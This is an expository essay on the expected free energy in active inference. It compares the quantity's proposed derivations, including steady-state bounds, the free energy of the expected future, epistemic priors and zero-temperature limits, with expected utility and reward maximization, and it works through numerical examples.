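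The surprise is different too. In the monograph and the walkthrough, it is the surprise of a state under the system's predicted distribution, whereas Millidge and colleagues measured it under the preferences. Since expected surprise under the preferences is never less than the entropy of the predictions,

FEF ≥ −E[ ln P̃(o) ] ≥ H[ Q(o | plan) ]

The second step of Friston's proof is the case where all three are equal. The walkthrough's inequality follows from the bound that Millidge and colleagues had already proved for the FEF.

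If we treat A and B as the system's own states, the gamble is an example of the converged case, because it produces A and B in the preferred proportions. Friston's formula gives 0.500, which equals the surprise, as his theorem requires. The usual formula for G gives 0.

Friston recovers an information gain only when the system affects external states exclusively through its active states. He takes this to mean that the predicted external states depend on the autonomous states and not on the sensory states. Read literally, this condition means that sensory states carry no information about external states in the system's predictions. Averaging over such predictions produces a divergence with a plus sign, like the 0.33 nats for the agent that ignored its barometer. Getting the minus sign requires averaging over external states that do depend on the sensory states.

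For discrete models, which most work on decision-making uses, Friston gives a bound on the surprise of a plan:

risk over states + ambiguity − ln P(plan) ≥ −ln P(plan | starting point)

At the steady state the starting point no longer matters, so the terms for the plan are equal and cancel. This leaves only the claim that risk plus ambiguity can't be negative, which is true of any plan. The inequality would also hold if ambiguity counted twice or not at all, so it gives no reason to prefer G to the alternatives. Friston then treats the two sides as approximately equal, which yields the rule that a plan's probability is proportional to exp(−G). This rule requires that a low G imply a probable plan and a high G an improbable one. An upper bound on surprise is a lower bound on probability, so the inequality supports only the first implication.

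### How the critics answer the steady-state argument

In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge and colleagues deal with the steady-state argument only in a footnote. They describe it as recasting the problem in terms of a Gibbs free energy, of which G is a special case. The question then becomes why an agent should minimize the Gibbs free energy.

In the walkthrough, Millidge and colleagues examine the assumptions at more length and list four that the free energy principle appears to need. The system must follow a memoryless stochastic differential equation with white noise. It must have a steady-state distribution that includes the external states. It must have a Markov blanket, which restricts how its parts can influence one another. Finally, a smooth one-to-one mapping must link its most likely internal states to the most likely external ones. They doubt that organisms strictly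 meet these conditions. Animals age and die, so none is in a true steady state, and X-rays reach neurons without passing through the senses. At best, the assumptions hold approximately and for a limited time.

They also regard the principle as an interpretation of existing dynamics. One can describe a system at a steady state as performing inference. This weakens the consistency argument, which holds only if the principle constrains an agent that is still choosing what to do.

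The walkthrough suggests that a designer can set an agent's preferences to the desired steady state, and that an agent minimizing expected free energy should then converge to that state. An agent that minimizes the formula that gives the upper bound may not. In the A/B example, the gamble matches the preferred distribution and scores 0.500, while A for certain scores 0.223, so the agent always chooses A and never reaches the distribution its designer specified. The upper bound is the sum of the divergence from the preferences and the entropy of the predictions, so an agent can lower it by making its future more predictable, even if that takes it further from the target.

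### What this means for G as a decision rule

A decision rule doesn't have to be a bound on surprise. Expected utility is derived from axioms about preference, not from Jensen's inequality, and nobody objects to it for that reason. Millidge and colleagues say they have no argument against using G as an objective, and they leave open which quantity, if any, the free energy principle requires. They also allow that continuous-time versions of the theory might contain a connection that their discrete treatment misses.

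Even if G were an upper bound on expected surprise, that would not make it a good rule, because a loose bound can rank plans quite differently from the quantity it bounds. The FEF with goals in the likelihood is such an upper bound, and it ranks the broken barometer above the working one although both have the same expected surprise.

Because of this failure, a proponent can't argue that agents must seek information because they minimize surprise, or that G is better founded than a reward with an exploration bonus because G's information gain follows from variational inference. The information gain needs a separate justification, which could be another derivation, its usefulness or evidence about how people behave.

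One such justification is that exploring involves a sacrifice now but brings a benefit later, once there is no information left to gain and G equals expected surprise. Millidge and colleagues accept this as a heuristic and note that reinforcement learning researchers defend ad hoc exploration bonuses in the same way. The justification works best when the agent can discover a lasting fact, such as whether a barometer is broken. In the A/B gamble, chance selects a new state every time, so each round offers another 0.500 nats of information however often the agent has played. G stays at 0, and the agent keeps choosing the gamble over a certain A.

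## Can it be derived from free energy minimization by another route?

A bound on surprise is not the only possible link between G and variational free energy. Other derivations start from different places, but each needs some assumption that makes the agent seek information. That assumption matters for the comparison with expected utility, which has no such term. (The numerical examples here are original arithmetic from the published formulas.)

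### A divergence between two futures

Millidge and colleagues begin from the idea that an agent should make the future it predicts resemble the future it wants. The agent therefore minimizes the divergence between the two, which they call the free energy of the expected future, or FEEF:

FEEF(plan) = KL[ Q(o, s | plan) ‖ P̃(o, s) ]

Tschantz and colleagues applied this quantity to reinforcement learning in 2020. Unlike G, it also works for perception. Once the agent has made an observation, Q gives that observation a probability of one and the divergence becomes ordinary variational free energy, so the agent can use one formula for the past and the future.

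With preferences over outcomes and the agent's own posterior as the second factor of P̃(o, s), the divergence splits into two terms:

FEEF = E[ KL[ P(o | s) ‖ P̃(o) ] ] − information gain

Millidge and colleagues present this as an extrinsic term and an epistemic term, so the attractive part of G seems to have survived. But the extrinsic term is not neutral about information. It equals the expected surprise minus the ambiguity, so it is higher for clearer observations. The information gain is the entropy of the predicted observations minus the ambiguity. Subtracting one from the other cancels the ambiguity:

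FEEF = −E[ ln P̃(o) ] − H[ Q(o | plan) ] = KL[ Q(o | plan) ‖ P̃(o) ]

With exact inference and outcome preferences, the FEEF is therefore just risk. The barometers, with equal preferences for both readings, show the cancellation:

| | Working barometer | Broken barometer |
|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic term | 0.298 | 0 |
| Information gain | 0.269 | 0 |
| FEEF | 0.029 | 0 |
| G | 0.424 | 0.693 |

An agent that minimizes the FEEF consults the broken barometer. It would learn something from the working one, but the clearer readings raise the extrinsic term by more than the information gain lowers the total. If the agent's inference is inaccurate, the FEEF also includes the average posterior error, which gives the agent a reason to avoid observations it can't interpret. An implementation might still explore if it approximates the two terms separately and they don't cancel.

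The FEEF removes one oddity of G by giving the 80/20 gamble between A and B the same score whether chance selects the hidden state or only adds noise to the observation. But the agent still prefers the gamble to A for certain, and now does so under both descriptions.

### Future observations as unknowns

In 2019, Parr and Friston proposed a generalised free energy, in which the agent treats future observations as unknowns, like hidden states. Millidge and colleagues describe the FEEF as closely related to it.

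This idea also shows how G differs from an ordinary variational free energy. If both observations and states are unknown, the agent needs a belief about both, so the ordinary formula contains ln Q(o, s | plan), as the FEEF does. G averages over the unknown observations but contains only ln Q(s | plan), which leaves out the agent's uncertainty about observations given the states. As a result, G equals the FEEF plus ambiguity for any preference model.

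Nuijten and colleagues describe later work by Koudahl, van de Laar and others that builds on the generalised free energy. These researchers take the variational free energy of the part of the model about the future and subtract the mutual information between states and observations, which is the information gain. Minimizing the result favours gaining information, and an agent can do it with message passing, a standard method in which parts of a model exchange local summaries. But the information-seeking term comes from the subtraction, as in the identity G = FEF − information gain. Nuijten and colleagues also note that this approach needs different objectives for different parts of the model, which they set out to avoid.

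### Steady states

Like Friston's bound, the argument in the appendix of *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* starts from a system that settles into a steady state, which represents its preferences. But this argument relates G directly to how often the system follows each plan.

Suppose the system has reached its steady state, so that plans and final states occur together exactly as often as the target distribution requires. The divergence between the two joint distributions is then zero, and rearranging it gives

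average of −ln Q(plan) = average risk over states + average uncertainty about the plan, given the final state

The last term measures how hard it is to tell from the final state which plan led there. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* instead uses a "Gibbs energy", a family of objectives that multiply the ambiguity by a factor, which is zero for KL control and one for G. For the equation to balance, the factor times the average ambiguity must equal the uncertainty about the plan. G is therefore the right member of the family only if the average ambiguity happens to equal the uncertainty about the plan.

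There is no general reason why they should be. If the final state includes which barometer the agent consulted, it reveals the plan, so the uncertainty about the plan is zero. The factor must then be zero too, although the barometers have ambiguities of 0.395 and 0.693 nats. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* calls such steady states "simple", and for them the argument leads to KL control instead of G.

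The equation also holds only on average over plans. It therefore can't establish that each plan's probability is proportional to exp(−G).

### Precise agents

*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* gives a derivation that doesn't need a steady state. It makes three assumptions:

- The agent and its environment evolve together as a stochastic process.
- The possible trajectories are countable.
- The agent is "precise", meaning that a sufficiently detailed description of the external trajectory determines everything the agent observes and does.

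The argument for precision is that people, unlike small particles, are large enough to obey classical mechanics. The agent's predictions are the probabilities of external and observable trajectories given its history and its future actions. Its preferences are the probabilities of the same trajectories given its history alone. From these definitions it follows that

−ln P(actions | history) = G(actions)

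so an action sequence with a lower G is more probable.

To see why, consider an external trajectory s that is possible under some sequence of actions. Because s determines the actions,

P(s | history) = P(actions | history) × P(s | actions, history)

Taking logarithms and averaging over s shows that the risk over states already equals −ln P(actions | history). The ambiguity must therefore be zero, which also follows from the fact that s determines the observations as well. The equation would still hold if G contained ten times the ambiguity, or subtracted it. The precise-agent assumption that the derivation relies on removes the term that was supposed to make the agent seek information.

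The preferences in this derivation are also unusual, because they are the agent's predictions averaged over its own probable actions. Suppose an agent consults the broken barometer nine times out of ten. Then G is −ln 0.9, or 0.105, for the broken barometer and −ln 0.1, or 2.303, for the working one. These figures depend only on the agent's habit, not on how accurate the barometers are or whether the agent benefits from consulting them.

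*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* presents this generality as a strength. Any reinforcement learning agent that meets the assumptions behaves like an active inference agent under some implicit models. But so does an expected utility maximizer that meets them, so the derivation can't show that agents depart from expected utility.

The formula has more content when a modeller chooses the preferences independently and lets observations be noisy, as *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* does in its algorithm. But then the ambiguity is no longer zero, and the equation no longer follows from the assumptions. The derivation describes the external world in full detail and explicitly sets aside the agent's representations of it, whereas the algorithm calculates G from the agent's own model. Friston makes a similar change in the 2019 monograph and calls it pragmatic. He first derives a steady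 state from given dynamics, but later picks a distribution and uses expected free energy to derive the dynamics.

### Doing without G

In *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, Kenny (2026) argues that active inference needs neither G nor the free energy principle. He considers an agent with a hidden Markov model, in which each state depends only on the previous state and each observation only on the current state. He assumes the agent should minimize the divergence of its beliefs from this model over the past and future together.

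For observations the agent has already made, this divergence is the variational free energy. For the future, the agent's belief about observations given states is the same as the model's, so that part cancels and leaves the divergence between two distributions over states. To choose a plan, Kenny puts a preference distribution in place of the model, which gives

KL[ Q(s | plan) ‖ P̃(s) ]

This is risk over states. G with state preferences would add the ambiguity.

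He prefers a divergence mainly for computational reasons. Standard variational methods update one part of the agent's beliefs at a time, and each update is guaranteed not to increase a divergence of this kind, but there is no such guarantee for G, however it is defined.

Kenny also finds that the usual derivation of G relies on two approximations. One treats the agent's belief about the state after an observation as equal to its belief before, which would make the information gain zero, as in Parr's proof. The other replaces the preference model with P̃(o) times the agent's own posterior. Without either approximation, the expected value of variational free energy is

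KL[ Q(s | plan) ‖ P̃(s) ] + H[ Q(o | plan) ]

which is the free energy of the future with state preferences. Kenny's objective differs from it by the entropy of the predicted observations. He interprets the entropy as a guard against overconfident predictions and says that only experiments can show whether it helps.

Suppose the two barometers are equally accessible and the agent has preferences only over the weather. Neither plan changes the weather, so Kenny's agent is indifferent between them. Adding the entropy term makes the agent favour the working barometer, but only because its readings are slightly more predictable (their entropy is 0.664 nats, against 0.693 for the other barometer). The agent could therefore also prefer a barometer that always reads low to an informative one.

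Kenny nevertheless expects his objective to encourage exploration. He proves that it is at least as large as the FEEF, which contains the information gain with a minus sign, and suggests that lowering the one will tend to raise the other. He adds that this is not guaranteed. The cancellation in the FEEF weakens the argument further, because the lower bound is just risk over outcomes. (Kenny's simplified version of the bound has the entropy of the states where it needs the entropy of the observations, which hides this.)

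He also proposes a way to score plans that takes less computation, by reversing the divergence to KL[ P̃(s) ‖ Q(s | plan) ]. Suppose the agent prefers A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. Getting A for certain then has an infinite score, the worst possible, because it rules out B, which has a positive preference. A fair coin toss between A and B scores only 0.193. The agent would prefer any gamble between A and B to getting A, its favourite outcome, for certain.

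### Epistemic priors

Nuijten and colleagues make the most direct attempt to recover G itself. They keep ordinary variational free energy and change the model instead. Their agent has beliefs about future observations o, states s, parameters A and plans. They multiply its predictive model by a preference distribution over states, P̃(s), and by three further factors, which they call epistemic priors:

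- For plans: e(plan) ∝ exp( H[ Q(s | plan) ] )
- For states: e(s) ∝ exp( −E[ H[ Q(o | s, A) ] ] ), averaging over the parameters
- For pairs of observations and states: e(o, s) ∝ exp( KL[ Q(A | o, s) ‖ Q(A | s) ] )

The prior for plans favours those that could lead to many different states. The prior for states favours those with predictable observations, and the prior for pairs favours observations from which the agent would learn most about the parameters.

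The variational free energy of this augmented model is

F = E[ ln Q(o, s, A, plan) − ln P(o, s, A, plan) − ln P̃(s) − ln e(plan) − ln e(s) − ln e(o, s) ]

The preference term contributes the negative expected log preference. The prior for plans subtracts the entropy of the predicted states, which turns that term into risk. The other two priors add the ambiguity and subtract the novelty. Nuijten and colleagues assume that Q factorizes into Q(o, A | s) Q(s | plan) Q(plan), and their Proposition 1 states that

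F = E[ G(plan) ] + complexity + constant

The complexity is the divergence of the agent's beliefs from its original predictive model, without preferences or epistemic priors. If the other beliefs are fixed, the best weights for the plans are

Q(plan) ∝ P(plan) exp( −G(plan) − C(plan) )

Here P(plan) is the prior probability of the plan in the original model, and C(plan) is the part of the complexity that concerns states, observations and parameters. If the agent's beliefs under each plan equal the model's predictions, C is zero. If the plans also have equal prior probabilities, the rule is the usual exponential one. Nuijten and colleagues acknowledge that a comparable formula for the weights already existed. They add a way to obtain it by minimizing a variational free energy.

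### Does this answer the criticism?

Under the proposition, an agent can, at least formally, use variational free energy for both perception and planning. This answers one version of the criticism, that planning by G requires a different kind of objective from perception. It also means that methods developed for variational inference can be used for planning.

This derivation doesn't explain why the agent should seek information. Nuijten and colleagues say they constructed the priors to produce G, not to express intuitive prior beliefs. The same method would work for almost any objective. For example, if e(plan) increased exponentially with the number of left turns in a plan, minimizing variational free energy would make the agent favour left turns.

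The method also reproduces a mistake in the target formula. Their G counts novelty twice, as does the version in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*. The epistemic priors produce this G as easily as they would a correct one.

Another difficulty is that the priors depend on Q, the belief the agent is optimizing. In ordinary variational inference, the model stays fixed while Q changes, so a lower free energy means a belief closer to the correct posterior. Here the model changes with Q. Even the "constant" can change, because the prior for plans is normalized by a sum that depends on Q(s | plan). This term stays constant when the agent varies only the weights of the plans. That is enough to derive the formula for the weights, but not to justify the rest of the optimization.

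Nuijten and colleagues describe the task as finding a fixed point, a belief that is optimal given the priors it defines. They report that gradient-based optimization converged reliably in all their test environments. This shows that the method can find a stable belief, but the belief may still be inaccurate.

Suppose the agent with preferences of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B chooses between A for certain and a fair coin toss, with all outcomes fully observed. If its beliefs follow the true odds, G is 0.223 for both options, so it should be indifferent. But if the agent can change its beliefs to minimize G + C, it comes to believe that the coin gives A with probability 2/3, and the coin's score falls to 0.105. If the agent treats the epistemic priors as fixed during each update, that probability becomes 0.8 and the score is 0.193. Either way, the agent favours the coin because it overestimates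 its chances of getting A.

This is the optimism that affects control as inference when an agent conditions on success. Nuijten and colleagues discuss the problem and correct for it in one of the objectives they use for comparison, but not in their own. Requiring the agent's beliefs to follow the model's predictions would solve it. The complexity would then be zero for each plan, leaving only G and the prior over plans.

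Now leave out the epistemic priors and keep everything else:

F = −E[ ln P̃(s) ] + complexity

If its beliefs are accurate, the agent now ranks plans by expected log preference, apart from any difference in the plans' prior probabilities. Minimizing ordinary variational free energy with a preference distribution therefore already maximizes expected utility, with ln P̃(s) as the utility. The whole difference between this and G comes from the epistemic priors.

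### From plans to policies

The proposition scores fixed plans, but the joint belief about states and plans contains more than a weight for each plan. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* uses it to recover a policy, by asking how probable each action is given the state that precedes it:

Q(next action | state) = Q(next action, state) / Q(state)

In one example from *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, a short route has an obstacle that blocks either the left or the right passage. The joint belief can represent the closed-loop policy "enter, then take the open passage" if its form doesn't make actions independent of states. Sophisticated inference gets the same flexibility from a tree search over possible futures. The paper claims that the two methods can represent the same kind of policy, but not that they always behave alike.

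Suppose each passage is equally likely to be open, and the agent has a preference of 0.9 for getting through and 0.1 for getting stuck. If the agent holds the priors fixed during each update, the joint belief gives "left" a probability of 0.9 when the left passage is open, because each fixed plan comes with the belief that its own passage will probably be open. This is harmless if the agent can see the passages before it chooses, since its overall belief about each passage is still 0.5. If it has to choose blind, the same joint belief is wishful thinking. The modeller therefore has to specify which later actions can depend on which facts.

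The question also arises for hidden facts, such as the goal's location in the maze that *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* uses as a test. A cue in the maze reveals this location. The joint belief lets later actions depend on the goal's true location, which is meant to represent what the agent would do after seeing the cue. But the formula allows this dependence even if the agent never visits the cue. A planner that cares only about reward then has no reason to visit it, because the calculation already matches its later actions to the goal. A utility maximizer would need the cue if its later actions could depend only on its observations.

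*Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* separates the objective, which comes from the epistemic priors, from the ability to respond to future states, which comes from the joint belief. This distinction is useful for the comparison with expected utility because a utility maximizer can respond to future states without having that objective. Extending G to policies doesn't supply the missing reason to value information for its own sake.

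### What would a derivation settle?

No derivation could make negative G and expected utility the same function. However G is derived, an agent that minimizes it would still prefer the 80/20 gamble to A for certain when chance selects the state. A derivation could show which of the two rules an agent ought to follow, or which organisms do follow, but only if its premises are independent of the answer.

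Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has premises of this kind. Its axioms concern preferences between gambles and don't mention expected utility, so a critic can reject one, such as independence, and see what follows. A comparable argument for G would have to start from conditions that people could accept without already accepting G, and one of those conditions would have to conflict with independence. One candidate is the idea that an agent should match a target distribution, but on its own it leads to the FEEF or to Kenny's divergence, both of which omit the ambiguity term.

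Sajid and colleagues claim that maximizing expected utility is optimal only in special cases. Premises that merely describe how agents behave can't support this claim if they also hold for utility maximizers. The claim needs a premise about what an agent should value, and the precise-agent derivation doesn't contain one.

A successful derivation would also have to determine how much weight information gain gets relative to preference. In G, one nat of information gain offsets one nat of log preference. The epistemic priors don't explain this rate. If we raise each of them to a power λ, the same proof gives an objective in which the entropy of the predicted states, the ambiguity and the novelty are all multiplied by λ. At λ = 1 the objective is G, and at λ = 0 it is the negative expected log preference. Every other positive value of λ is just as compatible with minimizing variational free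 energy.

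## When does minimizing it maximize reward?

An agent that minimizes G at an ordinary β can prefer a gamble to a certain reward, so minimizing G is not the same rule as maximizing reward. The two rules can still lead to the same choices. Da Costa and colleagues prove that they do under certain conditions, even when a decision takes several steps. Their theorems use a standard of optimality from control theory. (The numerical examples here are original arithmetic from the published formulas.)

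### Optimal choice over several steps

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a POMDP in which the agent always knows which state it is in. It has finite sets of states and actions, a fixed number of steps, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. Every state has a reward, and the agent tries to maximize its expected total reward.

A policy's value in a state is the expected total of the rewards still to come. A policy is Bellman optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state at any time. This standard is demanding because it includes states the agent may never reach.

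Backward induction finds such policies by starting with the last decision. For each state the agent could be in at that point, it picks the action with the highest expected reward. It then moves to the previous decision, taking the later choices as given, and repeats this back to the present. Da Costa and colleagues trace the method to Ernst Zermelo's 1913 work on chess. They prove that it produces Bellman optimal policies and that every Bellman optimal policy fits its rule. An agent that maximizes reward must therefore choose as backward induction would, even if it uses another method.

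*Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) identifies three conditions that make this step-by-step method valid. Some summary of the past must be enough to predict what comes next, the total return must build up one step at a time, and the way of averaging over uncertainty must be compatible with both. Expected total reward in an MDP meets all three conditions, with the current state as the summary.

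### The zero temperature limit

Da Costa and colleagues turn rewards into preferences over states with the usual exponential, P̃(s) ∝ exp(βR(s)). When states are fully observed, G is the risk over states, and it becomes

G(plan) = −β E[ total reward ] − H[ Q(states | plan) ] + constant

The constant is the same for every plan. In physics, β would be an inverse temperature, so "zero temperature limit" means β goes to infinity.

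As β rises, the reward term grows without bound, but the entropy does not. With N states and T steps, it always lies between 0 and T ln N. If one plan has the higher expected reward and another has the higher entropy, the plan with more reward has the lower G once

β > (difference in entropy) / (difference in expected reward)

This formula gives both the walker's threshold of 0.67 and the threshold of 1.39 for choosing between a certain reward and an even chance of it. Because there are finitely many plans, above some finite β a plan with higher expected reward always has lower G, and entropy only breaks ties. In the limit, the plan that minimizes G has the most entropy among those that maximize expected reward.

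An agent in this limit is still not quite an expected utility maximizer, which would be indifferent between plans with equal expected reward. The earlier choice between a certain reward of 1 and an even gamble between 0 and 2 is an example.

Da Costa and colleagues also describe the limit in terms of the agent's preferences, which become uniform over the most rewarding states and zero everywhere else. An agent with exactly these preferences could not use them to plan. Any plan that might visit another state would have an infinite G, and if the agent has to cross such a state to reach its goal, every plan would. The proof avoids this problem by following the agent's choices as β grows, without giving the agent the limiting preferences.

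They add that the agent chooses the plan that puts the most probability on the most rewarding states, but this isn't always true either. Suppose the possible rewards are 0, 0.9 and 1. One plan gives 0.9 for certain, and another gives 1 or 0 with equal probability. Only the gamble can reach the most rewarding state, but the certain plan has the higher expected reward, and minimizing G selects it when β is above 1.73.

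### One step, and the trouble with more

In the standard scheme, the agent weights each plan by exp(−G) and takes the action whose plans have the largest total weight. If only one decision remains, each action is a whole plan, so the agent takes the action with the lowest G. In the limit, this action maximizes expected reward. The standard scheme is therefore Bellman optimal for one step, provided the agent knows the transition probabilities and the rewards.

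The limit is essential to this result, though summaries sometimes omit it. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) describes the theorems as showing optimality for a single step under the standard scheme and for any finite horizon under the recursive one, without mentioning β. But the agent that chose a fair chance of a reward over the reward itself at β = 1 had only one step to plan, so a single-step horizon is not enough to guarantee optimality.

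Beyond one step, the standard scheme is not guaranteed to be Bellman optimal. Da Costa and colleagues attribute this to the way it sums weights, which includes continuations the agent would never choose once it got there. Suppose all outcomes are certain. Action A leads to a state where one of four further actions gives a reward of 1 and the other three give nothing, and action B leads to a state where all four give 0.8. At β = 5, the total weight is proportional to 151 for A and 218 for B, so the agent takes B, although A followed by the best further action gives more reward.

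This problem disappears in the limit of large β, because the plan with the highest expected reward eventually outweighs all the others combined. In the example, the agent switches to A once β passes about 6.9. The standard scheme therefore maximizes reward in this limit, over any number of steps, if every action's outcome is certain. The failure that remains at large β has a different cause and occurs only when chance affects the outcome.

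### A two-step example

An agent has two moves to reach a goal with a reward of 1. Every other state has a reward of 0. A risky first move takes it to one of two rooms with equal probability. In one room the left door leads to the goal, and in the other the right door does. The wrong door leads to failure. A safe first move takes the agent to a third room, where either door leads to the goal with probability 0.6.

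The fixed plans "risky move, left door" and "risky move, right door" each reach the goal with probability 0.5. Both plans that start with the safe move reach it with probability 0.6. But an agent that makes the risky move and then chooses the door based on the room it is in always reaches the goal.

The standard scheme compares only the fixed plans. Plans through the risky move have an expected reward of 0.5, against 0.6 for the safe move, and slightly more entropy, 0.693 nats against 0.673. The agent therefore mistakenly takes the safe move at any β above 0.2, and raising β further only strengthens its preference for that move.

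Replanning after each move doesn't help. If the agent made the risky move, it would see which room it was in, replan and open the correct door every time. But it gives the move only a 50 per cent chance of success, so it never makes it. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* makes this point about replanning in general, since the first choice still depends on scores for fixed continuations.

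An expected utility maximizer that scored the same fixed plans would also take the safe move, so the mistake is not specific to G. An agent needs closed-loop planning to find the better option under either objective.

Scoring each step separately and adding the results can hide the problem. Implementations often do this because scoring whole sequences of states takes a lot of computation, and Da Costa and colleagues give it as a practical approximation. In the example, it counts the same uncertainty twice, once about the room and again about reaching the goal, so the agent makes the risky move at any β below 7.1. The agent reaches the goal every time if it replans, but it made the move for the extra entropy and still expects to fail half the time.

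### The recursion

Sophisticated inference, which Friston and colleagues proposed, replaces the score of a plan with the score of an action in a given state. In an MDP, the version that Da Costa and colleagues analyse is

G(a | s) = KL[ Q(s′ | a, s) ‖ P̃(s′) ] + E[ G(a′ | s′) ]

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action with the lowest G in that state. The second term is absent at the last decision, so the calculation starts there and works backwards, as in backward induction.

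The two-step example has six states (the start, the three rooms, the goal and failure). At β = 5, the correct door in either of the first two rooms has a G of 0.03 and the wrong door has a G of 5.03, so the agent can count on choosing the correct door in either room. Adding this 0.03 to the first step's risk of 4.34 gives the risky move a total of 4.37.

| First move | Chance of goal, fixed plan | G, fixed plan | Chance of goal, recursive | G, recursive |
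|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 0.5 | 6.87 | 1 | 4.37 |
| Safe | 0.6 | 6.39 | 0.6 | 6.39 |

The recursion changes only the score of the risky move, because what the agent finds in the third room doesn't affect which door it chooses.

Da Costa and colleagues prove that this scheme is Bellman optimal for any finite number of steps in the limit. The proof works backwards from the last decision, where the one-step result applies. For any earlier decision, suppose all later choices maximize reward. Then G is −β times the expected reward from that point on, minus some entropy, plus a constant, so for large β the current choice also maximizes reward. If several actions tie on reward, the agent again takes the one with the most entropy in its future states.

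The argument also shows that the agent is certain to maximize reward if β is above T ln N / Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in value between a best action and one that isn't best, in any state at any time. With ten states, ten steps and a smallest difference of 0.01, this threshold is about 2,300. A much lower β is often enough, but the guarantee requires a higher β as the number of steps grows, because the agent can collect entropy at every step.

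We can see this by writing out what the recursion maximizes. Apart from a constant, each step contributes

r(s, a) = β E[ R(s′) | s, a ] + H[ P(s′ | s, a) ]

This is an ordinary reward that depends on the state and the action, and its second part rewards actions with unpredictable results. The recursion is therefore Bellman optimal for r at any β. The limit is needed only to make r agree with the original reward. The two repairs are independent, since the recursion turns fixed plans into a policy and a large β removes the influence of entropy.

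### How sophisticated inference works in practice

Friston and colleagues take the word "sophistication" from economics, where it means having beliefs about beliefs. Their agent computes what it would believe after each possible observation and evaluates its later actions under that belief. These evaluations form a tree that branches over actions and then over the observations each action might produce. An action's score averages over everything below it in the tree.

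Their scheme differs from the theorem's in two ways. First, it assumes the agent will choose its later actions with probabilities proportional to exp(−G), while the theorem assumes it will choose the best one. In the two-step example at β = 1, the agent would expect to open the correct door only 73 per cent of the time. At β = 5 it would expect to do so over 99 per cent of the time, and as β goes to infinity this difference disappears.

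The other departure comes from cutting the search short, and it does not disappear. A full tree grows too fast to search, so in their simulations Friston and colleagues stop following a branch when its probability falls below 1/16. Suppose a move has a one in twenty chance of leading to a room where every exit is disastrous. The search stops at the room, so the score leaves out the disasters beyond it. Raising β gives reward more weight, but it can't make up for consequences that the search leaves out. The optimality proof covers only a complete search.

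"Any finite horizon" also has to mean the whole length of the problem. Friston and colleagues simulated a rat that knew its maze. It got stuck behind a barrier when it planned three steps ahead, but found the way round when it planned four. They describe this rat as minimizing Bayesian risk, which is expected utility with its sign reversed, so it found the longer route through deeper planning, not because of a bonus for information.

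### Hidden states

When the agent can't observe the state directly, G gains an ambiguity term:

G(plan) = −β E[ total reward ] − H[ Q(states | plan) ] + ambiguity + constant

Ambiguity is also bounded, so a large enough β makes it negligible, and the fixed plan that minimizes G is again among those that maximize expected reward. Da Costa and colleagues conclude that, in the limit, the standard scheme still maximizes reward for one step and sophisticated inference still does so for any finite number of steps. The recursion now runs over beliefs. Rosas and colleagues explain that a belief the agent updates after each observation can serve as the summary of the past that backward induction requires.

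The results also need a new condition, that inference is exact. Suppose the two rooms in the example look alike, but a sign in each names the correct door with probability 0.8. An agent that follows the sign reaches the goal 80 per cent of the time, so the risky move is still better. If approximate inference led the agent to treat the sign as only 55 per cent reliable, it would take the safe move, however large β was. Da Costa and colleagues point out that the published version of sophisticated inference does not generally perform exact inference, so the reward it collects in practice depends on how good its approximations are.

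Among plans that tie on reward, the agent now prefers high entropy over states and low ambiguity. Da Costa and colleagues interpret this as choosing the observations that are most informative about the states. But low ambiguity means only that the state makes the observation predictable. A barometer stuck on "low" has no ambiguity. Suppose the agent can consult either this barometer or a working one, the weather is the only hidden state, and neither barometer affects the reward. The stuck barometer scores 0.67 on the tie-break and the working one scores 0.28, so the agent would consult the stuck one.

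Friston and colleagues state that sophisticated inference, in the zero temperature limit, recovers Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximizes reward while planning for how its own beliefs will change. Their paper opens with a gambling machine that has one arm that pays, one that loses, and a third that reveals which is which. They describe it as "engineered to confound" agents that follow Bayesian decision theory, because every sequence of moves has the same expected payoff. The payoffs are equal only if the agent fixes its moves in advance, which was also the limitation of the utility maximizer in Sajid and colleagues' maze. Friston and colleagues' statement about the zero temperature limit implies that a pure reward maximizer can solve the problem with closed-loop planning, in which each move can depend on what the agent has observed.

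### What the limit can establish

The theorems show that a modeller can build an active inference agent that maximizes reward, and they identify the kind of planning it needs. They don't show that negative G is an expected utility at ordinary values of β. In these theorems, minimizing G maximizes reward because the terms that distinguish G from expected reward are too small to do more than break ties.

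The proofs use only one property of the entropy and ambiguity terms, which is that they stay bounded as β grows. The results therefore can't support G over any other objective that adds a bounded term to reward.

They also make it hard to claim both curiosity and a guarantee of optimal reward for the same agent. An agent gives up reward to satisfy its curiosity only if β is low enough, but the guarantee requires a β high enough to prevent this. A modeller can choose a value between these for a particular task, but no finite β is high enough for every task, since some gamble always has a lower G than a sure reward.

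Expressing reward maximization in terms of probability doesn't require a limit either. Minimizing expected surprise under the agent's preferences maximizes expected reward exactly at any positive β. Rosas and colleagues give the same result using cross-entropy. A large β is needed only because G also subtracts the entropy of the predictions.

Da Costa and colleagues also predict that sophisticated inference will "vastly outperform" the standard scheme in most tasks that involve maximizing reward. This doesn't follow from the theorems, which don't establish how much reward the standard scheme loses. The loss is zero in the limit if outcomes are certain, but it can be large if later choices need to depend on chance outcomes, as in the maze that *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* uses to compare the two schemes.

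### A limiting case of a wider aim

Da Costa and colleagues instead see reward maximization as the limiting case of active inference in which preferences become so sharp that only the best attainable reward matters. Reinforcement learning starts from the principle that an agent should maximize reward, whereas they describe active inference as being about systems that maintain their own structure over time by matching a target distribution. They don't claim that the limiting case describes people. They think experiments should determine whether people maximize reward, minimize G or do something else.

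One of the advantages they list for active inference is hard to reconcile with the theorems. They argue that planning over sequences of actions goes beyond ordinary policies because order can matter, and it is better to explore before exploiting than after. But the policies they define already depend on time as well as state, so they can prescribe one action early and another later. If the policy depends on the agent's beliefs, it can also stop exploring as soon as the agent has learned enough, which a fixed sequence can't do. The standard scheme was not optimal because it relied on fixed sequences.

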